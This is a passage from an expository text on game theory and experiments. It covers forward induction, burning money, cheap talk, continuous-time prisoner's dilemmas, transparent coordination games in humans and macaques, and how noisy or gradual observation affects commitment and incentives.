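Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, gave one player a choice between taking 300 points and entering a battle of the sexes. In that game, each player's favourite outcome paid that player 600 points and the other player 200. Subjects played 22 rounds with anonymous partners, switching between the two roles. Schipper and Zhou report that in the last 11 rounds, first movers took the 300 points 20% of the time and entered to play for their favourite outcome 78% of the time. Second movers yielded 92% of the time.

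This is close to what forward induction predicts, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for it. Giving one player an option also sets her apart from her partner, and both may then treat her favourite outcome as the obvious one. To test this, Cooper and colleagues reduced the option to 100 points. Refusing 100 reveals no plan, because she would get 200 even in the equilibrium she likes less. In another version, one player chose before the other, who could not see the choice.

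| Version of the game | Share of battles that ended in the first mover's favourite outcome |
|---|---|
| No option, simultaneous choices | About 20% |
| One player chooses first, unseen | 62% |
| Option worth 100 | 63% |
| Option worth 300 | 90% |

Most of the rise from 20% to 90% therefore occurred even when a first step revealed nothing. Forward induction may explain the rest, but players chose whether to turn down the 300 points, and those who did may have been more determined than those who took them.

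Paying to play can also change people's behaviour without revealing a plan. Cachon and Camerer (1996) studied groups of nine players who each picked a number from one to seven and were paid partly according to the group's median. They attribute part of the apparent success of forward induction to "loss-avoidance", in which players avoid choices that would certainly lose them money and expect others to do the same. Loss-avoidance can affect choices even when the fee is compulsory and paying it is therefore no evidence of anyone's intentions.

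A different set of payoffs produced much less entry. Schipper and Zhou reanalyse an experiment by Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel in which 154 students played 50 rounds. First movers could take 7 or enter a game in which one equilibrium paid both players 6. They took the 7 in 88% of cases. In about 10% they entered and chose the action that leads to the 6–6 outcome, and in only 2% they entered and played for more than 7. Roughly four out of five entries therefore did not fit any rational plan, yet 57% of second movers responded as if the first mover had one. In this experiment, an observer who relied on forward induction would usually have been wrong about what the first mover would do next.

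### What players say they were thinking

Because choices alone can't show how players reasoned, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked subjects to report their thinking in detail during a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many subjects understood forward induction very well, and those who did were more likely to play as it predicts.

Among the 230 subjects, first movers took the outside option 62% of the time and entered to play for their favourite outcome 36% of the time, while 78% of second movers yielded. Evdokimov and Rustichini found that first movers often understood what entering would signal but doubted that their partners would. With Ann's payoffs, a 78% chance that Ben would yield would make going out worth 2.34 to her, more than the 2 from working, so a player can lose out by underestimating how well her observer will understand her move.

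Even behaviour that matches forward induction may have other causes. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had subjects play against a computer that often began with a move backward induction would rule out. Subjects responded much as forward induction predicts, but they may have concluded that the computer liked taking risks, which would be an inference about its type rather than its plan.

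### Experiments with burning money

The theory of burning money is harder to test, because it predicts that nobody will burn any. In *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, Huck and Müller (2005) found that first movers burned money only about 6% of the time, which fits the theory but could also mean that players ignored a pointless way to lose money. They added a control in which the first mover chose between two identical copies of the game. This choice can't reveal a plan, but first movers still tended to get their favourite outcome, much as they did when they could burn money. When Huck and Müller presented the burning game as a table of payoffs instead of a sequence of moves, the first mover had no advantage.

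Moving first thus explains their results at least as well as forward induction does. With outside options, moving first explains much of the effect, but not the difference between giving up 100 points and giving up 300.

### Announcing the same plan

Ann could tell Ben that she is going to the concert. In an ordinary battle of the sexes, this message is self-signalling, because if she were planning to go to the match, she would want Ben there too. She has no reason to lie, so Ben can believe her without seeing her give anything up.

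Cheap talk also worked very well in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 1989, Cooper and three colleagues let one player announce a choice before a battle of the sexes game. Pairs reached that player's favourite outcome about 95% of the time, slightly more often than when a first mover had turned down 300 points, and nobody had to give up an option. But an announcement, like a first step, is less effective when the other side can answer with its own. When both players could make announcements, only about 60% of pairs coordinated.

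A first step has an advantage over an announcement when the speaker would say the same thing whatever she planned. Suppose Ann earns a commission worth 1.5 if Ben goes to the concert. Even if she is going to the match, she wants him at the concert, because she gets 1.5 if he goes there and only 1 if he joins her. Ben therefore has reason to doubt her when she says she is going to the concert. But if he sees her turn down work worth 2, he can still infer that she is going to the concert, since she can't get more than 1.5 by going to the match.

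This works only if Ben knows how large the commission is. If the commission were 2.5, Ann could turn down the work, go to the match while Ben sat alone at the concert, and still be better off.

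## When both sides can watch and react at once

Ann turns down the work once, and then she and Ben learn nothing more about each other until they arrive at the concert or the match. Often, though, both sides can keep watching each other and change their actions at any time. Game theorists call this continuous time, as opposed to play in fixed rounds.

Airlines came close to watching and reacting at once in the early 1990s, when a computerised system let them monitor their rivals' fares and change their own quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, note that the US Department of Justice blamed the system for making it easier to keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. An airline that undercut its rivals could win extra passengers only until those rivals noticed and matched its fares.

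### Why a betrayal gains so little

Suppose two players earn points continuously in a one-minute prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 10 points a minute while both cooperate and 4 while both defect. While only one defects, the defector earns 14 and the cooperator earns nothing.

If one player defects halfway through and the other takes 0.6 seconds to respond, the defector gains only 0.04 points before the response. She then loses almost 3 points, because both players defect for the rest of the minute. Against someone who would otherwise cooperate to the end, a player gains overall only by defecting in the last second.

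Offering cooperation also risks little. A player who stops defecting and waits 0.6 seconds for an answer loses 0.04 points if none comes, and gains about 5.9 if her partner joins her and stays. The offer is worth making if she thinks there is even a 1% chance of this. If the minute is divided into eight rounds, and she has to wait a whole round for an answer, the chance must be about 10%. If there is only one round, she never gains by cooperating.

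The players therefore need much less trust in each other's intentions than they would in a slower game. A player doesn't have to know beforehand whether her partner is sincere when she can find out with almost no loss and retreat if he isn't.

As the game nears its end, each player still wants to defect slightly before the other, so cooperation could unravel from the last second back to the first.

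### What theory predicts when the ending is known

One way to analyse the game is to treat the shortest possible reaction time as one round. The minute then contains a fixed number of rounds, and backward induction implies that both players defect in all of them, however many there are.

In 1989 Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe reached the opposite conclusion by letting the length of a round shrink to zero. Backward induction starts from the last moment at which anyone can act, but continuous time has no such moment, because more moments always remain before the end. A player can also respond to a defection immediately, so nobody gains by defecting first. Simon and Stinchcombe assumed that players can switch actions only a limited number of times, then repeatedly removed every strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. The only outcome left was for both players to cooperate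 from start to finish.

In James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod's 1993 model, a player who changes her action must keep to the new one for a short time, and players accept any result that is close to the best available. As the delay shrinks to zero, almost any pattern of play becomes possible if it gives each player at least what they would get from constant defection. They could cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or take turns exploiting each other, which would earn each of them 7 points a minute. Because the model allows so many outcomes, it is hard to prove wrong and gives an observer little idea of what to expect.

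Roy Radner had found a reason in 1986 why cooperation might last until near the end even when play consists of rounds. Let x be the payoff to a lone defector and y the payoff to each player when both defect, with joint cooperation still worth 10. Suppose a player decides to keep cooperating until her partner defects. Her best choice would have been to defect one round before he did. By waiting, she misses a gain of x − 10 in that round, and in the next she gets 0 instead of y. Averaged over T rounds, she therefore loses at most

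(x + y − 10) / T.

With x = 14 and y = 4, this loss is 1 point if there are eight rounds but only 0.13 points if there are 60, regardless of when her partner defects. Defecting too early can hurt her much more, because she loses 6 points for every round in which they could still have cooperated. If she defects 30 rounds too early in a game of 60, her average falls by 3 points.

A player who accepts 0.13 points less than the best possible result can therefore keep cooperating without guessing when her partner will stop. In an eight-round game, she would have to risk a tenth of what she earns from cooperation. Radner's argument predicts that cooperation lasts longer when players can react faster, but may still break down near the end.

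### Prisoner's dilemmas that last a minute

Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions on undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Anonymous pairs played 60-second games, and the computer drew new pairs for each one. In continuous play, subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting with a click, and the other player's screen showed the change in less than a twentieth of a second. Other sessions divided the 60 seconds into eight rounds or allowed only one choice, and players saw their partner's choice only when the round ended.

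The table shows the median share of time in which both players cooperated, after they had played 12 games to learn.

| Lone defector (x) | Each, if both defect (y) | Continuous play | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mean cooperation rate was nearly 80% in continuous play, about 30% when players had eight rounds, and zero when they chose only once. With eight rounds, cooperation disappeared when mutual defection paid 8 instead of 4. In continuous play, the payoffs made little difference.

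Cooperation usually lasted until the last few seconds. The share of cooperating players fell below 75% with five seconds left and below 50% with one second left. Backward induction is clearly wrong about these games. Simon and Stinchcombe's model is nearly right but does not predict the collapse at the end. Radner's argument fits best. John Nash guessed the pattern in about 1950, when he wrote that players in a long prisoner's dilemma should roughly cooperate, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

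Friedman and Oprea turned Radner's argument into a formula. They assumed that each player picks a moment near the end to stop cooperating, and stops sooner only if the other player does. If these moments are spread evenly over the last part of the game, the median share of time in mutual cooperation should be

1 − √2 · xτ / (10 − y),

where τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the game. When the formula gives a negative number, it predicts no cooperation.

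They then ran new sessions with x = 18 and y = 4, in which the number of rounds ranged from two to 60. The formula predicts cooperation 93% of the time with 60 rounds, 86% with 30, 72% with 15, 47% with eight, and none with four or two. The results were close to these predictions. Cooperation never got started with two or four rounds, and with 60 one-second rounds it was almost as common as in continuous play.

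This is stronger evidence than the fit to the first sessions, because Friedman and Oprea had built the formula to explain those. They admit that other strategies could also be near-equilibria and would give different predictions. But the new sessions leave little doubt that faster responses increased cooperation, because the same people played the same game at all six speeds.

### Brief moves as offers and threats

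Three-quarters of the continuous games began without mutual cooperation, because the computer chose the starting actions at random. Nearly all of the pairs in these games eventually reached mutual cooperation, and half did so within three seconds. Typically one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later.

A bluffer could easily have made the same switch. Friedman and Oprea calculated that starting to cooperate or defect nearly always changed a player's earnings by less than one cent. The switch was therefore weak evidence of what a player would do later, but players could withdraw within a second if a partner's offer turned out to be false.

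Players also defected briefly in the middle of a game, perhaps to test whether the other was paying attention. The median response took 0.62 seconds. When a player stopped cooperating with more than ten seconds left, that player was the first to resume cooperating in 82% of cases, and the other player was first in 16%. An observer who saw a single defection at second 30 and concluded that the player had turned hostile would usually have been wrong.

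### Known and unknown endings

Most relationships don't end at a time both sides know in advance. In experiments played in separate rounds, people cooperate more when the ending is random, as theory suggests, because they have no known last round to reason backwards from. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this also holds when players can react almost immediately.

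The subjects were 192 students, mainly from the University of Bologna, who could change their action about six times a second and never met the same partner twice. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment but lasted about 20 or 60 seconds on average.

| Length and ending | Mean time spent cooperating | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
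| 60 seconds, known | 65.5% | 82.5% | 18.1% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 66.9% | 75.1% | 64.9% |
| 20 seconds, known | 63.3% | 82.6% | 15.8% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 52.3% | 65.9% | 46.8% |

In the longer games, the type of ending did not significantly affect how much people cooperated. In the shorter games, people cooperated significantly more when the ending was known, the opposite of the usual result. Bigoni and colleagues knew of no theory that predicts more cooperation at the start when the ending is known. They suggest that a known ending may make it easier for players to settle on the best equilibrium.

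Bigoni and colleagues' subjects learned to stop cooperating later as they played more games. In the 60-second games, cooperation ended on average 5.8 seconds before the finish in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven. In previous experiments with ordinary rounds, people stopped cooperating earlier as they became more familiar with the game.

Bigoni and colleagues suggest that results like these may explain the behavior of two ferry companies on the English Channel. The companies raised their prices substantially once it was clear that the Channel Tunnel would soon take much of their business, although the approaching end of a profitable market might have been expected to start a price war. The economist Stefan Szymanski, who described the case in 1996, had suggested a different reason, that the companies had become less afraid of regulators.

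A player's first action was also weak evidence of their last. In the 60-second games with a known ending, 20% of the players who started by cooperating were cooperating at the end, compared with 10% of those who started by defecting. A cooperative start had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 as evidence of a cooperative finish, the same as a promise to cooperate in Duffy and Feltovich's game of chicken. In games with random endings and the same average length, the ratio was about 1.4.

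Both sides could still cooperate for most of the minute. Each needed to predict only the next half-second or so, and their partner's current action was a very good guide to that.

### Larger groups and finer choices

Fast reactions help less when many people have to cooperate at once. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), groups of two, three, four, six or nine people played continuous prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random, after a minute on average. Payoffs depended on the share of the other members who cooperated, so a lone defector earned the same in a group of nine as in a pair.

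Suppose a player can either defect throughout or cooperate until anyone defects. Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculated, for the simplest of their payoff tables, how likely each of the other players must be to cooperate for cooperation to be worth trying. If everyone can respond within a tenth of a second, the minimum probability is about 0.2% in a pair, 4% in a group of three, 12% in a group of four and 45% in a group of nine. It rises with group size because one defector is enough to end cooperation, so a player needs to trust everyone else in the group.

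In the experiment, pairs cooperated 57% of the time and groups of nine 13%. Groups of four or more rarely got all their members to cooperate at once. Players in these groups could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they couldn't aim a response at the defector.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also ran sessions in which players could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation from none to full. Cooperation was much lower than in the sessions with two actions, even though the slider let a cautious player begin with a little cooperation and add more as the others followed. Only a few pairs ever reached nearly full cooperation.

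Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for others to follow. Small movements of the slider are also hard to interpret, which may have contributed. When players have only two actions, one who switches to cooperation has plainly offered all she can, but a player who moves her slider to 20% could be making a first offer or hoping that 20% will be enough to keep the others cooperating.

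The farms on the flood bank did better with small steps because neither could undo its work. A player with a slider can return it to zero at any time, so each increase gives her partner no lasting benefit.

### Watching and talking together

In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014), people could talk while they watched one another. Groups of four played for ten minutes. Each member divided 25 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the group account paid 0.3 to every member, so whoever contributed it lost 0.7 while the group as a whole gained 0.2. Members were therefore strongly tempted to contribute nothing.

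Some groups could move their tokens at any moment, with everyone watching, while others made one choice a minute. Half of the groups in each condition could also chat freely.

Without chat, continuous time helped only slightly. The median contribution was about 16% of the maximum, and contributions declined over the ten minutes, as they did in groups that chose once a minute. With both chat and continuous time, the median rose almost immediately to 100% and stayed there. With chat and one choice a minute, the median was less than half that.

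Oprea and colleagues think talk was necessary because brief moves are ambiguous in a group. In a pair, a player who cooperates for a second and then stops is obviously inviting the only other player to join in. In a group of four, each of the others may think it is someone else's turn, or wait to see who responds. Groups that could send only a few preset messages, such as "go left" and "go right", did not contribute significantly more than groups that couldn't communicate at all.

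The chat records help explain why free conversation worked. Agreements among three of the four members usually collapsed, which makes sense because each of three contributors gets back only 0.9 for each token they put in. Groups needed an agreement among all four. In continuous time, members almost never broke such agreements, and when someone briefly did, the others complained and that person soon resumed contributing. The groups that chose once a minute made only three four-way agreements before the late stages, and members broke two of them.

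There were only five or six groups in each condition, so these details are suggestive at best. But the main comparison bears directly on the choice between words and actions. Promises to contribute weren't binding and visible contributions were hard to interpret, but the two together worked far better than either did alone, because members learned from the conversation what to expect from each other and could see on the screen at once if they weren't getting it.

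Groups have less need to talk when everyone wants the same result. In the minimum-effort game that Deck and Nikiforakis studied, almost all groups reached that result just by watching everyone's choices. Seeing only some of the choices may not be enough.

Suppose six people stand in a circle and each can see only the two next to her. With the payoffs from the earlier example, she should choose the highest effort only if there is more than a 50% chance that everyone else will. If she sees that both neighbours have chosen it, she still can't see the other three people. If each of them is 90% likely to have chosen it, there is a 73% chance that all three did, so she should choose it too. If each is only 75% likely, the chance falls to 42%, and she should not.

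### Seeing a choice that cannot be changed

During a penalty kick, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's run-up for signs of where the ball will go, and the kicker watches for the goalkeeper to move early. Neither can be sure of seeing anything useful in time, and the kicker can't change the shot after striking the ball. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for situations like this.

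In a transparent game, each player has some chance of seeing the other's choice before making their own, but at most one player can do so in any round. If the players are equally fast, each has the same chance p, so p can be at most one half.

Suppose Ann and Ben play such a game when they decide between the concert and the match. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 4 and the other gets 3. If they go to different events, both get 2 when each is at their own favourite and 1 when each is at the other's favourite.

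Imagine that Ben goes to the match unless he sees that Ann has already chosen, in which case he joins her. Ann has to choose without having seen what Ben did:

1. If she picks the match, Ben will be there too, and she gets 3.
2. If she picks the concert, she gets 4 if Ben sees her choice in time and 2 if he doesn't.
3. The concert is therefore better if Ben is more than 50% likely to see her choice.
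4. Since she hasn't seen his choice, that probability is p / (1 − p), which is above 50% when p is above 1/3.

When p is below 1/3, the game has the usual three equilibria, and the players have to find some other way to decide who gives in. When p is above 1/3, the only equilibrium is for each player to head for their own favourite unless they see the other choose first, in which case they follow. Once Ben sees Ann choose, he doesn't need to work out what she intends, because she can no longer change her choice.

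Unakafov and colleagues also simulated populations that played the game repeatedly. Each player's strategy could depend on the previous round, and strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Coordination was common only when players had a high chance of seeing each other's choices.

In the prisoner's dilemma, visibility had the opposite effect. In a one-time game, cooperation cannot survive, however likely players are to see each other's choices. In the repeated game, populations soon learned to cooperate when players rarely saw each other's choices, took longer when they sometimes did, and cooperated far less when they often did.

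This seems to contradict Friedman and Oprea, whose subjects could see each other's choices all the time and cooperated more than anyone else. But the effect of seeing a choice depends on whether the person who made it can still change it.

In Unakafov and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose Ben sees that Ann has cooperated. He can defect and get 5 instead of 3, leaving Ann with nothing, and she can't respond until the next round.

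Suppose payoffs build up during the round and both players can change their choices at any moment. If Ann needs 1% of the round to react, Ben gains 0.02 by defecting and then loses 1.98 because they both defect for the rest of the round. Ann loses only 0.03 before she responds, so she no longer has to worry much about cooperating first.

Friedman and Oprea's experiment included both situations in a single game. Players could respond to a defection for most of the minute, but not in the last half-second, so any choice then was effectively final. By that point, most pairs had stopped cooperating.

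An agent who wants to reassure a partner in a prisoner's dilemma therefore gains little by cooperating irrevocably where the partner can see it, unless the partner has some other reason to cooperate in return. Being unable to turn back is more useful in a coordination game. If Ann could still leave the concert, Ben might go to the match and wait for her to give in. Steps that become binding give a player the same advantage.

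### Turn-taking in humans and macaques

*Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game* (Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues, 2023) tested the coordination game on people and rhesus macaques. Two players sat face to face with a transparent touchscreen between them and reached for a red or a blue target. Each could see the other's hand start to move. One player had learned to prefer red and the other blue. The payoffs were the same as in the example of Ann and Ben. People received 1.5 euro cents for each point, and macaques received a small amount of liquid.

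Nobody told the human players the payoffs. Ten of the 19 human pairs learned to take turns, so that each player got their favourite about half the time. Another five pairs settled on one colour, which always favoured the same person, and the other four failed to coordinate. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 people in the turn-taking pairs could explain the payoffs, but only one of the other 18 could.

All nine macaque pairs learned to coordinate, and they earned about as much as the human pairs that coordinated. None of them took turns as people did. Five pairs each kept to one colour. The other four each kept to one side of the screen, and because the computer placed the colours at random, both monkeys got their favourite about half the time. Someone who looked only at the rewards might have mistaken this for fairness.

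Moeller and colleagues then trained two of the monkeys with a human partner working for the experimenters. When these two monkeys later played each other, they did take turns, but because each was sometimes quicker. They usually chose the target preferred by whichever monkey moved faster, since the slower one saw where its partner was reaching and followed, much as the theory predicts for players who can often see each other's choices. Human players switched away from their own favourite as often as towards it, which suggests that they were trying to share.

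## When actions are seen through noise or only in part

Friedman and Oprea's subjects saw each other's choices on a screen, without error. An incumbent watching a building site through a fence may mistake a warehouse for a battery plant, or see the walls but not the machines inside. Such errors and gaps make a first step weaker evidence of the agent's intentions and, in theory, can also remove the agent's reason for taking it.

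### Why slight noise can cancel an advantage

Alpha, the cell maker, gained by producing early because Beta saw the cells and cut its own output. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a first mover loses this kind of advantage if the other side observes its choice with even slight error.

In the version below, Alpha first chooses a large or normal output, and Beta then chooses a small or normal one. Alpha's payoff is listed first.

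| | Beta: small | Beta: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha: large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Alpha: normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Beta sees Alpha's choice perfectly, it answers a large output with a small one and a normal output with a normal one. Alpha then chooses the large output and gets 5. If Beta sees nothing, Alpha does better with a normal output whatever Beta does, so both choose normal and Alpha gets 4.

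Now suppose Beta relies on an informant who is right 99% of the time. Alpha might hope to choose the large output and still get 5, but this is not an equilibrium:

1. In equilibrium, Beta correctly predicts Alpha's strategy, so it is certain that Alpha chose the large output.
2. If the informant reports a normal output, Beta concludes that he has made one of his rare mistakes. No evidence of this kind can lower a probability of 100%.
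3. Beta therefore chooses the small output whatever he reports.
4. Alpha can then switch to a normal output and get 6.

In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both choose normal and Beta ignores the informant. Alpha gets 4, the same as if nobody were watching. This holds even if the informant is wrong only once in a million reports.

A small cost of looking can have the same effect. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, if the follower must pay a little to see the leader's action, the leader does no better than if the action were invisible. Beta has no reason to pay if it already knows what it will find.

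### Some doubt makes observation useful again

Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that when the noise is small, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome.

With the payoffs above, Alpha chooses the large output 99% of the time in this equilibrium. In 10,000 plays, the informant would report a normal output correctly 99 times and wrongly 99 times. After such a report, Beta therefore faces even odds that it is true and is indifferent between its two choices. Beta picks the small output after 49% of these reports, which makes Alpha indifferent as well. Alpha earns 4.99 on average, so it loses almost nothing to the noise.

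*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) used the same payoffs and found that this equilibrium exists as long as the informant is right at least 75% of the time. But there is also a third equilibrium, in which Alpha hardly ever chooses the large output. Theories of learning don't clearly favour the equilibrium Alpha wants. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) compared several and found that most can lead players to the outcome with no advantage for the leader, which is often the only outcome they predict in the long run.

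A more natural solution is to suppose that Beta doesn't know exactly what Alpha wants. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, added this kind of uncertainty about the leader to the game. For example, suppose 5% of firms in Alpha's position always choose the large output, perhaps because their machines can't run slowly, and another 5% always choose the normal one. The other 90% have the payoffs in the table.

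If those 90% choose the large output, 9,500 firms out of 10,000 do so, and the informant wrongly reports a normal output for 95 of them. He correctly reports a normal output for 495 of the other 500. A report of a normal output is now right 84% of the time, so Beta should believe it. By the same arithmetic, Beta should believe a report of a large output even if it expects the 90% to choose normal. Beta therefore always acts on the informant's report, and an ordinary Alpha gets 4.98 from the large output and 4.02 from the normal one. The advantage returns without anyone randomising because the unusual firms are more common than the informant's mistakes.

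Maggi's general result is that when the noise is small, the outcome must be close to the one the leader wants, except possibly where a range of types all behave alike.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that the negative results all assume the observer has no doubt about what the agent will do. Real observers nearly always have some doubt about an agent's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they have a reason to watch what the agent does, and the agent has a reason to influence what they see.

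The kind of mistake the observer makes also matters. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's main example, the second mover either sees the first move perfectly or sees nothing, and the first mover doesn't know which. With the payoffs above, suppose Beta chooses the small output when it sees nothing, because it expects a large output from Alpha. If Alpha chose the normal output instead, it would get 4 if Beta saw and 6 if Beta didn't, compared with 5 for keeping to the large output. Alpha therefore keeps to the large output whenever the chance of being seen is above 50%. A clear view 60% of the time can sustain a commitment that a 99% reliable informant can't if neither side randomises, because Beta can't dismiss what it sees as a mistake.

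### How people treat a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their payoffs differed from those above but lead to the same equilibrium strategies. In three sessions, 20 pairs played five rounds, with new partners each time. In a fourth session, 11 pairs played ten rounds. Subjects drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the follower would receive a false signal.

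| Chance of a false signal | Leaders who tried to commit, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70% |
| 1% | 65% | 95% |
| 10%, five rounds | 35% | 70% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 27% | 82% |

The equilibrium without randomising predicts 0% in the last three rows. Many beginners did behave as if they had lost their advantage, at least when there was a lot of noise, but they changed their minds with experience. Oddly, leaders committed more often with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller think that subjects in the session without noise understood the game by the second round and got bored.

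Followers mostly treated the signal as a fact. When it indicated that the leader had committed, they refused to give way about 8% of the time, compared with 10% when they could see the leader's actual choice. When it indicated that the leader had not committed, they acted on it about 86% of the time. In the randomised equilibrium, they would have done so 51% of the time with 1% noise and 63% with 10% noise. They behaved more like observers who are unsure what kind of leader they face, which was sensible because the leaders varied a good deal.

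### Gradual evidence

An observer can see at once whether a foundation is there, but many partial actions become clear only slowly. Suppose a coastguard is watching a small boat that is either heading for a harbour to the north or just fishing. A boat heading for the harbour moves north at an average of 100 metres a minute, which is called its drift, while a fishing boat has no drift. Wind and waves also push either boat at random, typically by 100 metres in one minute. These pushes partly cancel out, so over four minutes they typically add up to 200 metres rather than 400.

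If the random pushes follow the usual bell curve, a movement of x metres north in t minutes has a likelihood ratio whose natural logarithm is

x/100 − t/2.

After four minutes, a boat making for the harbour should be about 400 metres north. The logarithm is then 2, so the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by

(difference in drift / noise)² × t/2.

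Here the difference in drift divided by the noise is 1 per square root of a minute. If this ratio were half as large, the coastguard would need four times as long to get the same evidence.

She could also be unlucky. After four minutes, about 16% of boats heading for the harbour would have moved less than 200 metres north, and so would look more like fishing boats. After 16 minutes, about 2% would look that way.

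The formula uses only the total distance and the time. The result is the same whether the boat went steadily north or wandered south first, because the minute-by-minute logarithms add up to the figure for the whole trip. So if the drift is constant and the coastguard knows how large the noise is, two photographs taken four minutes apart give her as much evidence as a film of the whole four minutes.

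But the film lets her decide earlier. Suppose she starts with even odds and wants to be right 95% of the time. If she must choose in advance when to take the second photograph, she needs to wait about 10.8 minutes. If she watches continuously and stops as soon as she is 95% sure, she needs 5.3 minutes on average, because the direction of many boats soon becomes obvious.

A film provides more evidence when the boat's behaviour may change. A decoy that goes north for two minutes and south for two more should end up about where a fishing boat would, so the photographs can't distinguish them. The film would typically give her a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of the decoy. Continuous observation is therefore most valuable against an agent that may reverse its first steps, like the incumbent in Caruana and Einav's model that prepares for a fight and later stops.

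### Sudden evidence

The coastguard might also listen for radio calls. Suppose boats making for the harbour call the harbour master 0.5 times a minute on average, and fishing boats 0.1 times. Each call multiplies the odds that the boat is making for the harbour by 5, and each minute of silence multiplies them by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

She has to count both the calls and the silences. One call in four minutes gives a ratio of 5 × 0.67⁴, or about 1, so it is no evidence either way. Two calls give a ratio of about 5, and complete silence gives 0.2. Someone who counted only the calls would become too confident that boats were coming in.

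When a boat is making for the harbour, its movement and its radio calls provide similar amounts of evidence per minute, averaging about 0.5 and 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. The movement shifts the odds slightly all the time, whereas the odds fall slowly while the radio is silent and rise fivefold as soon as a call comes.

### When watching more often weakens incentives

This difference matters a lot if observers want to influence an agent's behaviour as well as predict it. Fast reactions make cooperation easier when partners see each other's choices exactly, but when the observations are noisy, partners who react quickly may be acting on very little evidence.

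Suppose two partners share the profits of a business, and each is tempted to slack. They see only their joint profits, which also vary by chance. If one partner slacks for a month, profits fall by as much as they typically vary by chance in that time. The partners agree to close the business for a while whenever profits in a review period are more than two standard deviations below the level expected from full effort. The closure has to cost each partner just enough to cancel the expected gain from slacking.

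| Time between reviews | Chance of closure if both work | Chance if one slacks | Cost of mistaken closures to each partner, per $1 that slacking would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2.3% | 50% | $0.05 |
| One month | 2.3% | 16% | $0.17 |
| One day | 2.3% | 3.5% | $1.92 |

Partners can learn almost nothing about each other's effort from one bad day. With daily reviews, honest partners would lose nearly twice as much from mistaken closures as either could gain by slacking. They could make fewer mistakes by requiring stronger evidence of slacking, but they would then need a harsher penalty to deter it, and the penalty can't exceed what the business is worth.

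Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce analysed this problem in 1991 and found that partners may do better if they receive their information late and in batches. Adding up the figures every four months isn't enough if the partners still see them every day, because a partner who knew that the first three months had gone well could safely slack in the fourth.

Sudden bad news doesn't have this weakness. Suppose there are 0.5 accidents a month if a partner slacks and 0.1 if both work. If each accident leads to a closure, mistaken closures cost 25 cents per dollar of gain from slacking, however often the partners check, because an accident is five times as likely when a partner slacks. Good news is much less useful for daily checks. If large orders arrive 0.5 times a month when both work and 0.1 times when one slacks, most days pass without an order either way. Closing after every such day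 would cost more than $70 per dollar of gain from slacking.

In 2010 Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed how gradual information and sudden events differ when players act very often. Bernard (2016), in *Continuous-Time Repeated Games with Imperfect Information*, explains that players can use gradual information to provide incentives only by transferring value from one to another, while they can use sudden events either to transfer value or to destroy it. If one partner pays the other a fine by mistake, the pair is no poorer overall, whereas a mistaken closure hurts both. But fines require separate evidence about each partner, which joint profits don't provide. Bernard also gives conditions under which very patient players can come close to the best joint result using gradual information alone, so noise does not always prevent cooperation.

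### When the agent can push the path

So far, the fishing boat's skipper has not tried to mislead anyone. Suppose he now wants the coastguard to believe he is heading for the harbour, and steers north at 60 metres a minute.

If the coastguard doesn't suspect this, the evidence will slowly mislead her. By her formula, the logarithm of the odds that the boat is making for the harbour rises by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 a minute on average. After 40 minutes, she would typically put those odds at about 55 times her initial estimate.

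If she does know that fishing boats steer north at this speed, she no longer draws the wrong conclusion from the movement, but she learns much less from it. The difference in drift has fallen from 100 metres a minute to 40, and the evidence she gets each minute is proportional to the square of that difference. She now needs 25 minutes to get as much evidence as she previously got in four. If the skipper could match the speed of a boat heading for the harbour, she would learn nothing from the movement.

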